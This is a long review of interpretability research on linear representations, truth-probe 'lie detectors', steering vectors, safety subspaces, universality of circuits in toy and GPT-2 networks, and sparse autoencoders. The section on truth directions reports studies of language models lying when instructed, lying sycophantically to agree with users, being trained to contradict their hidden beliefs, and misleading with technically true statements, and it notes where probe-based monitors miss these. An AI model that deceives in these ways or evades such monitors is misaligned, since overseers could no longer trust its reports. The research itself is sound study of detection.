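Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should specify one model, one layer, one feature, one set of test inputs and the largest error allowed. It should also specify whether the model uses the feature or the feature is merely readable. This makes each claim testable, and it also splits a claim about all neural networks into thousands of smaller ones.

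### The form that survives

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the weak form well. The survey lists linear representations of sentiment, latitude and longitude, political outlook, refusal and many other concepts, in models from several developers. Many of these representations passed an intervention test as well as a probe. Most of the reported exceptions in language models are circles and spirals, which fit the wider definition or come close to it. It is therefore reasonable to expect a common, clearly defined concept to be linearly accessible somewhere in a large language model.

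The strong form has no comparable support. The onion is a counterexample to it for neural networks in general. For language models, the circles refute the version in which every feature has one dimension, and the evidence for the version that also allows features with more dimensions comes from features that people thought to look for. Olah guessed that a Claude model had at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million his team had extracted, so even a long list of features that fit the claim covers a small and unusual part of what the model contains.

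Smith raises the more basic concern that even a complete list of directions might leave out part of what a network has learned. A network that plays chess must have learned how a knight moves, but this rule may be spread over many small computations without any feature that stands for it.

The theory doesn't yet match the experiments. The proofs that training favours linear features apply to a model's last layer, where the output is computed from weighted sums of the activations. But probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

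Perhaps the most useful recent result predicts where linear structure will appear. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear formula could map a model's representation of one thing to its representation of a related thing. This worked for pairs that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study had found that models were accurate on both kinds of fact. So far this is only a correlation, but training models on text in which the rare pairs have been made common would test whether frequency causes the linear structure.

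## Does one direction carry a broad trait such as truth?

Some researchers have claimed that language models have directions for broad traits such as truth, honesty or safety. These claims are bolder than those about sentiment or latitude, because the same direction has to work whatever the text is about. "Paris is in France" and "seven is larger than four" have almost nothing in common except that they are true. If one direction separated true from false statements on every subject, it could serve as a lie detector, showing when a model writes something that its activations represent as false.

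A model could plausibly develop such a direction because keeping track of truth helps it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a one-layer network trained on pairs of statements, where either both are true or both have random endings. After a false first statement, the network predicts the end of the second better if it relies less on memorised facts, and it learned a direction that tracks truth. The same may apply to real text, since a text with one falsehood is more likely to contain another.

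### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

The best-known evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote sets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, and versions containing "not", "and" or "or". They ran the statements through three LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation vectors at the end of each statement.

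They then plotted each set of vectors along the two directions in which it varied most, which can be found without the true/false labels. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate clusters. They had built each set so that its statements differed in little besides truth, which makes this separation less surprising.

Transfer between sets is a harder test. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*". A direction that represented whether the first number is larger, rather than whether the statement is true, would produce this pattern. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along a common direction, and Marks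 and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

True sentences tend to be more probable text than false ones, so a truth probe might only be detecting probability. A probe trained to tell probable endings from improbable ones, in text that made no factual claims, scored worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable. Probability alone therefore does not explain the success of the truth probes.

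Finally, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations while the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they subtracted the average vector of false city statements from that of true ones and added the difference to the activations for false translations. This closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's answers to false and true translations. Adding a direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, closed only 33 per cent, although that direction classified the translations about as well.

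However, the likelihood direction closed 70 per cent of the gap, so the baseline for this experiment is far above zero. In the largest model, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on these translations, so the translations are a poor test of which one the intervention changes.

### What "not" does to a truth probe

Earlier in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that two existing kinds of truth probe "fail to generalize in very basic ways". One kind lost roughly 20 per cent of its accuracy when the statements contained "not".

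In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered the explanation that truth occupies two dimensions. Position along the first depends only on whether the statement is true. Position along the second also depends on truth, but its sign flips when the statement contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a feature like the second might represent close association between the terms in a statement, since "Paris" and "France" are associated even in a sentence that denies Paris is in France.

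The table uses invented strengths of 1 for general truth and 2 for association. The probe's weights are the average true vector minus the average false vector. The weights on general truth and association are in the ratio 1 to 2 when the probe is trained on only the first two statements, and are 1 and 0 when it is trained on all four.

| Statement | General truth | Association | Score, trained without "not" | Score, trained on all four |
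|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The first probe gets both negated statements wrong, even though the model does represent whether they are true. Training the probe on more varied statements fixes this. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies. It calls its two-dimensional finding universal because the finding held in several models.

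*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of four models. It scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored nearly 1 on such statements and nearly 0 on negated ones.

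The association-like direction dominated at layer 7. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, the two directions accounted for about equal shares of the variation, and in deeper layers the general truth direction dominated. The two-dimensional plane therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing. This partly supports the idea of a single truth direction, at least for simple facts in the later layers.

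### Near-perpendicular directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven question-answering tasks, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between similar tasks but mostly failed between dissimilar ones. Neither training on six tasks nor replacing the linear probe with a more complicated network produced a good probe for the seventh.

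These probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is different from whether a statement it reads is true. A model can get a sum wrong without representing anywhere that its answer is wrong. The probes' failures are therefore stronger evidence against a universal error detector than against a direction for truth.

"Orthogonal" is also too strong. Azizian and colleagues counted directions as nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity was below 0.5, which includes angles of just over 60 degrees. Random directions would be far closer to perpendicular. Despite its title, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that no pair of correctness directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31 across three benchmarks and five models. Using one benchmark's direction on another sometimes made the model's answers worse.

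Two probes can have a low cosine and still rank every statement identically. Suppose their weights are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), but the activations vary only in the first dimension. The cosine is 0.1, yet only the first weight affects the ranking, and it is the same in both probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that its data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. When the cosine was weighted by how much the test data varied in each direction, it predicted transfer almost perfectly. This is largely expected mathematically, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. But the result shows that the ordinary cosine is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

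### How far truth probes transfer

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with the user. Poulis and colleagues instead made the statements harder to check.

| Study | Trained on | AUROC on the same kind | Tested on | AUROC there |
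|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | One of five kinds of truth | Above 0.95 | Sycophantic lying | About 0.55 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counts over two cities | Nearly 1 | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step arithmetic | High | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |

The last row is good evidence for something general, since arithmetic and geography have little in common. A probe trained on the statements about counts over five cities scored 0.82, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure on them. Wording also affects the direction. When Poulis's group put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those for the same facts without the question.

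Ying and colleagues argue that general truth directions exist even where transfer fails, because a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. But a probe could do this without a general direction. If three topics had completely separate truth directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a probe with the weights (1, 1, 1) would succeed on all three and do no better than chance on a fourth topic with its own separate direction. Distinguishing a general direction from a combination of separate ones requires testing the probe on a topic left out of its training. Azizian's group ran that test for answer correctness and saw large drops in performance.

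Ying's group also found several mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across all the domains. So even where general truth directions exist, there may be no single truth direction. Changing the activations using domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while using the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction when it answers.

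### Obedience mistaken for truth

A probe can transfer to a new topic and still measure something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one test, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compares the right answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words scored 0.07, meaning it nearly always ranked the correctly formatted wrong answer higher. The same probe scored 0.98 on a test that separated truth from likelihood, so that test alone would have made the probe look sound.

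The group, which includes Bürger, then added training examples in which the instructions call for a false answer. The new probe scored 1 on the obedience test, but it was trained to pass that test, so its results on role-play are more informative. The researchers had models answer as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then tested the probe on true and false answers that followed the same role-play instruction. It scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.9 on two other models, although its training statements covered only city locations, translations and chemical symbols.

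This is probably the best evidence so far for a broadly useful truth direction. But another lie detector passed all three of the group's tests for confusions on one model and still scored 0.17 on role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confusions to find.

Lies trained into a model are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to say things that contradicted their hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations performed much worse. A model can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead with statements that aren't false, which even a perfect truth probe would not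 flag.

### Steering with an average

A direction that works well for detecting a trait may still be a poor way to control it. Braun examined a common form of steering on 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, the method takes 250 multiple-choice questions and runs each through Llama 2 7B twice, first with the answer that shows the behaviour and then with the other. It subtracts the second run's activation vector from the first's and averages the differences over the questions. Adding this average to the activations in layer 13 should make the behaviour more likely on new questions.

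Steering makes the intended answer more likely on average, but not reliably. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that steering made the intended answer less likely on 29 to 43 per cent of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. Across individual behaviours, the share of these reversals ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so a change of subject doesn't explain the reversals.

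Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond to steering. One was how closely the differences for individual questions agreed in direction with their average. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the steering direction.

The lengths of the vectors indicate how much the differences vary in direction. If they all pointed the same way, their average would be as long as a typical difference, but differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average, which implies an angle of roughly 60 degrees between the two. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long, which implies an angle of over 75 degrees. Random differences would give a ratio of about 22 for the 500 questions in this measurement, so even for the hardest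 behaviours the differences share a direction, though it makes up only a small part of each one.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. The seven prompt types gave quite different directions for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that one fixed shift cannot approximate how the model represents some behaviours. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one fairly old model answering multiple-choice questions.

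### No separate place for safety

Developers train models to avoid harmful behaviour, but further training can weaken that avoidance, even on harmless data. If safety occupied its own subspace of the weights, meaning a limited set of directions in which the weights can change, developers could protect that subspace and let training change the weights in other directions.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested whether safe behaviour has its own linear subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. In the weights, the subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour in general. In the activations, harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping representations. The paper concludes that defences based on isolating a safety subspace face fundamental limits.

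This finding is consistent with reports of a direction for refusing requests, because changing a direction can affect refusal even if the same direction also matters for other behaviour. But it counts against the stronger claim that part of the network handles only safety. The evidence comes from five models in two families, so it can't rule out a separable subspace in other models, or one that a different method would find.

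### What one dataset supports

Finding a truth direction on one dataset shows only that a weighted sum of the activations separates statements labelled true from those labelled false, in that model, at that layer and with that wording. Even this claim depends on comparing the score with the right baseline. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), an axis in a small Qwen model scored 0.938, but shuffled labels gave an average of 0.588 rather than 0.5, because picking the best of many layers raises the score even when the labels are random.

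To say that the direction represents truth, the researcher also needs to test it on topics left out of the training and on examples in which truth conflicts with likelihood, association and obedience. The researcher can say that the model uses the direction only if changing the activations along it works better than changing them along a rival direction, such as one for likelihood.

By these standards, there is good evidence that several models have directions that track the truth of simple factual statements across many topics. The evidence does not support a single direction that marks truth in every context. Failures on negation, counting and flattery are direct evidence that the probes tested so far have not found one.

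## Do separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits?

A truth direction is specific to one model, so anyone who wants to use one in a new model has to find and test it again. This would take much less work if all networks learned the same things. *Universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features or circuits. A *circuit* is a group of connected units that carries out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve in a picture.

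### From matched units to a speculative claim

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the test images correctly. Hidden units have no fixed order, so the group had to match them before comparing the networks. They matched each unit in one network to the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity had the highest correlation with it across the test images.

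In the first layer, correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to near 0.3 for the worst. Even 0.3 probably overstates the similarity of the worst pairs, because the best of 96 candidates will usually show some correlation even if none of them detects the same feature. The match was closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only occasionally. They also found that groups of units in two networks often cover the same subspace even when the individual units differ. For example, one network might use six units for faces and another five, leaving one unit without a match.

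Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned universality into a general claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main examples were two kinds of unit they had seen in four well-known image networks with different designs. *Curve detectors* respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and *high-low frequency detectors* respond where fine detail meets a smooth area.

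"Zoom In" called its universality claim "deliberately speculative" and compared it to an 1839 claim about how cells form, which turned out to be badly wrong. It said that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal" and that it was unclear whether these simple visual features were "the exception or the rule". Olah and his colleagues still suspected that universality was likely true.

Olah and colleagues also explained why correlations like those of Li's group could not show whether networks learn the same features. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same photographs, so their activity will correlate even though they detect different things. A better test would be to work out what several features do in one network, and then show that the same weights connect the same features in others. This takes a lot of work for an image network,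 so researchers turned to small networks that learn exact mathematical tasks.

### Adding on a clock

The most studied of these tasks is *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2 because 9 is 2 more than 7. The network receives two numbers, scores every possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score.

The network can compute the scores by placing the seven numbers around a circle, like the weekdays in Mistral 7B. The score of an answer *c* is then cos(2π(5 + 4 − *c*)/7), which is 1 if *c* is at the same place on the circle as 5 + 4 and lower otherwise. On this circle, each number is one seventh of a turn after the previous one. The network can also use circles where the step is two or three sevenths. The number of sevenths is the circle's *frequency*.

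| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Every frequency scores the right answer highest, but their scores for the wrong answers differ, so adding the frequencies together widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998.

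The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. It can find the position of 5 + 4 by combining these values, without adding the numbers directly. The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine for 2. Nanda and colleagues had found a method of this kind in a network trained to add modulo 113.

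### One method, many choices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the method to other tasks. One task is to combine two shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network has to output. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a *group*. The numbers from 0 to 6 form another group under addition modulo 7.

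Each element of a group can be assigned a matrix, a table of numbers that describes how to turn or reflect a space. The matrices can be chosen so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the two elements combined. The basic sets of such matrices are called *irreducible representations*, or irreps, which are unrelated to a network's representation of its inputs. For modular addition, the irreps that matter consist of rotations of a circle, with one irrep for each frequency.

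Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up a matrix for each of the two inputs, multiply them, and then multiply the product by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. A candidate's score is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of the result, which is highest when the candidate's matrix equals the product. For modular addition, this score is twice the one in the table.

Chughtai and colleagues tried seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds each, and reported that every network used this method. But across 50 seeds on the five-card shuffles, the networks differed in which irreps they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. They called this "compelling evidence for weak universality, but against strong universality". By weak universality, they meant that all the networks follow a common principle but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily.

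### Two readings of the same network

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six cards but found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from one trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. According to the paper, the hidden units instead check where individual cards go.

A unit that checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5 adds up one contribution from each of two shuffles. The first shuffle moves card 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 respectively. The second fills position 5 from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to position 2 and the second fills position 5 from position 2, card 1 ends up in position 5 and the contributions, 2 and −2, cancel. If the second fills position 5 from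 position 4 instead, the total is 4, so the unit is active and lowers the score of every shuffle that puts card 1 in position 5.

A negative total also means that card 1 ends up elsewhere, but the ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. Checking all 25 combinations of card and position is enough to identify the shuffle. The shuffles that put card 1 in position 5 form a *coset*, and the networks used several other kinds of coset.

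Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six. Over 99 per cent of the hidden units treated all the shuffles in a coset alike at least partly, and most did so almost perfectly. They then tested this explanation by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as expected if the two contributions cancel. Replacing the ReLU with a function that makes negative totals positive reduced the networks' error.

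Chughtai's team and Stander's team disagreed about how the same kind of network works, although both described its units correctly. Chughtai's team saw that each unit's weights come from a single irrep, and Stander's team saw that the weights are constant on cosets. These properties overlap because a function that is constant on cosets can contain only certain irreps. A network that just counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula. Both teams also removed parts of their networks, but this shows which parts matter rather than what they calculate.

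Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that involves both matrices and cosets. For example, with four cards placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. A matrix describes the whole movement, as in Chughtai's account, and the shuffles that send a given corner to the same place form a coset, as in Stander's. Each hidden unit tracks one corner for each of the two inputs and computes the difference between where they land along a fixed line. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

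Wu's group compared this account with the older ones by testing how much each helped to prove about a network's accuracy. They wrote programs that must guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation allows shortcuts. For example, if it implies that an idealised network treats every pair in the same way, the program can check one pair and then calculate how far the real weights could depart from the ideal. Where the explanation leaves something unexplained, the program has to assume the worst case.

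The group trained 100 new networks on the five-card shuffles. The coset program could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any of them. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair. Chughtai's account treats the ReLU step as a black box, and Wu's group could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

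A guarantee of zero does not show that the coset account is false, because Wu's group wrote the program for this competing explanation themselves and admit that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot hold and got similar results, so those interventions were weak evidence for cosets.

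The new account is incomplete too. All 100 networks showed both the irreps and the cosets, but the account gave no guarantee for roughly half of them. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found departures from the account, such as missing combinations of corners. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two older accounts as "unified by Wu et al." Wu and colleagues make the same claim in places, but elsewhere they call their work only "a step towards unifying" the accounts, which fits their results better.

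Their account does explain one of Chughtai's puzzles. The networks learned one irrep of the five-card shuffles far more often than another with matrices of the same size. The common one needs 5 corners, and so 5 × 5 = 25 hidden units, while the other needs 10 corners and 100 units, most of the 128 in Chughtai's main network. Across all the irreps, the networks learned those with fewer corners more often, so the choice is less arbitrary than it first seemed, even if nobody can predict it for a given seed.

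### Clock or pizza?

Modular addition produced a similar dispute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, to add modulo 59. Transformers use *attention* to control how much information flows from one part of the input to another, and the group held it constant in some of the networks. Ordinary attention can multiply one input by another, which the trigonometric method (the "clock") requires, but constant attention can only add them.

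Zhong and colleagues found that the networks with constant attention used another method, which they called the "pizza". These networks take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on the sum of the numbers, so the slice of the circle containing the midpoint gives the answer. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the numbers get further apart, and the slices are hard to distinguish near the centre.

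Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and the clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both sums. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. A second circle with frequency 2 gives 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3, so a network that adds the scores from the two circles can handle both sums.

This difference can be used to test which method a network uses. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the network with constant attention, but hardly at all in the ordinary transformer. When the group isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. As they varied the attention and width of the networks, they saw sharp transitions from one method to the other.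 Some networks used neither method and placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. In the networks Zhong's group had published, they looked at all the hidden units of one frequency together, just before the ReLU. A clock should place the inputs on the rim of a circle, but in the supposed clock network the inputs formed a filled disc, the same shape as in the pizza network. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" and that universality may hold after all.

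The disc is strong evidence against the clock as Zhong's group described it, since the disc comes from their own network. It is weaker evidence that the two networks do the same thing from start to finish, because their scores depended on distance to very different degrees, and two networks can begin with the same disc and process it differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a network forms a new shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), when it receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. They count the disc as a flattened torus, so both shapes belong to one class.

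*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for agreement at a more general level. It compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from a few remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. This works because 15 is 3 times 5. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, so the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

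In this account, the clock and the pizza are different ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. That may well be right, but a more general description will always fit more networks, so it supports universality only if it also rules something out. The prediction about the number of frequencies does this, because a network could violate it.

### Units shared by five copies of GPT-2

No one can check a language model against a known formula in this way, so the evidence there comes mostly from matching units across networks, as in Li's study. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated the correlation between every unit in one copy and every unit in the others.

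They also subtracted a null baseline from each unit's highest correlation with any unit in another copy. The baseline was the unit's highest correlation with any of a set of random mixtures of that other copy's units. They averaged the difference over the other four copies and called a unit universal if the average exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units, or about 1.3 per cent, met this threshold. The share was 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2 and about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

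These percentages depend on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled value for it. They also depend on what the score measures, since a unit with a correlation of 0.9 to its best match would still fail if some random mixture reached 0.45. The 1 to 5 per cent is therefore the share of units that match much better individually than as mixtures, and the other 95 per cent or more of what a model learns isn't necessarily unique to its seed.

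The universal units usually had a clear meaning. Some respond to a single letter, and the group found such units for 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond to a comma just before the current word, to medical text, or to the position in the passage. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also used five GPT-2 models, reports that such units appear early in training and become more common. Over 80 per cent of them are still universal at the next checkpoint. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

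Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have fewer universal units, since GPT-2 medium had a much smaller share than GPT-2 small. Shi, Han and colleagues pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the subtracted baseline could produce this difference, because it can also change with model size. If the best random mixture improves faster than the best real match, the score falls even though the units match as well as before. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether this happens, but they proposed testing it by using the same baseline for every size.

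Size may not explain the difference. Pythia-160M has as many layers and units per layer as the small GPT-2, yet its share is close to that of the medium GPT-2. Something else about the small GPT-2 models must raise their share, and Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these models contain more near-duplicate units.

More recent work supports a modest version of the result. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that the individual units of separately trained language models match better than randomly rotated axes do. In the Pythia models, this advantage is near zero before training and grows late in training, so the models learn it. But the advantage is small. Averaged over layers, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 in matching score, depending on the task.

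Some regularities appear only across whole populations of units. In all five copies of the medium GPT-2, units that make a particular set of next words more likely become increasingly common through the second half of the network. At the very end, they are suddenly outnumbered by units that make such a set less likely. Gurnee's group found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. A researcher could rely on this pattern in a new model without knowing what each unit does.

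### The family or the exact circuit?

For modular addition and group multiplication, the family of solutions is nearly universal. Hundreds of networks from several teams use circles or their equivalents in other groups, and theory is beginning to explain why. *Sequential Group Composition* analyses how irreps emerge during training in networks that start with very small weights, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves results for a related setting. But the networks in which Zhong's group found lines and other curves are exceptions, unless a later analysis shows that those shapes are really circles.

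The exact circuit is not universal, because networks trained from different seeds often learn different frequencies or irreps. When they do, reordering the units of one network cannot turn it into the other. Researchers can expect to find circles in a new network of this kind, but they will have to measure which ones.

In language models, it is too early to say that even the family is universal. Researchers would first need a reliable way to find the circuit for a task in a single model, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this is difficult. The study searched for the circuit behind one task 15 times in each of five language models, using different inputs. In Pythia-70M, the connections common to these circuits were enough to recover 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, which is about twenty times larger, they recovered only 14 per cent. The common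 connections still did hundreds of times better than random ones, so the searches had found something real. But if two searches of the same model can produce such different circuits, a difference between the circuits found in two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

Single units may also be the wrong thing to compare. Gurnee and colleagues took their low percentages as a sign that most of what a language model does isn't organised by unit. This is one reason others have looked for agreement in the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders, or in whole representations.

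## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features every time?

Under superposition, the natural parts of a language model are directions rather than single units. Researchers look for these directions with *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), the tool used to find the circles of weekdays and months. Many hoped that an SAE would list a network's true features. If it did, every run should return the same list.

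### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on the activation vectors of a larger network. Its hidden units are called *latents*, and there are usually many times more of them than entries in the activation vector. The first half of the SAE, the *encoder*, calculates a strength for each latent. In the simplest design, each latent is an ordinary ReLU unit, so its strength is never negative. The list of strengths is called the *sparse code* because nearly all of them are zero.

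The second half, the *decoder*, stores a direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation vector. These directions form the SAE's *dictionary*.

Training lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>).

Here *x* is the activation vector, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and each *z* is the strength of one latent. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises the use of latents, and λ sets the balance between them. A newer design, the TopK SAE, drops the second part and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input.

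Suppose a layer with two units represents "red" along (1, 0) and "car" along (0, 1), and a text about a red car gives the vector (3, 4). The table compares four ways to encode this vector when λ is 1. The last row uses a separate latent for red cars, with the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Active latents and strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
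| Car 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Red 3, car 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Red car 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows are equally accurate and differ only in their penalty. This is how sparsity lets an SAE select some directions over others. But here the penalty is lower with a latent for red cars, even though the network built the vector from two separate features.

### One true list?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trace the hope for a complete list of features to Elhage's group, who wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Such a list might let us check that a model will never lie. But this assumes that there is one correct way to divide a network into features, and that SAEs find it.

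*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this by comparing SAEs of different sizes. The researchers found that smaller SAEs miss some information, and that the latents of larger ones often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, much as "red car" breaks down into "red" and "car".

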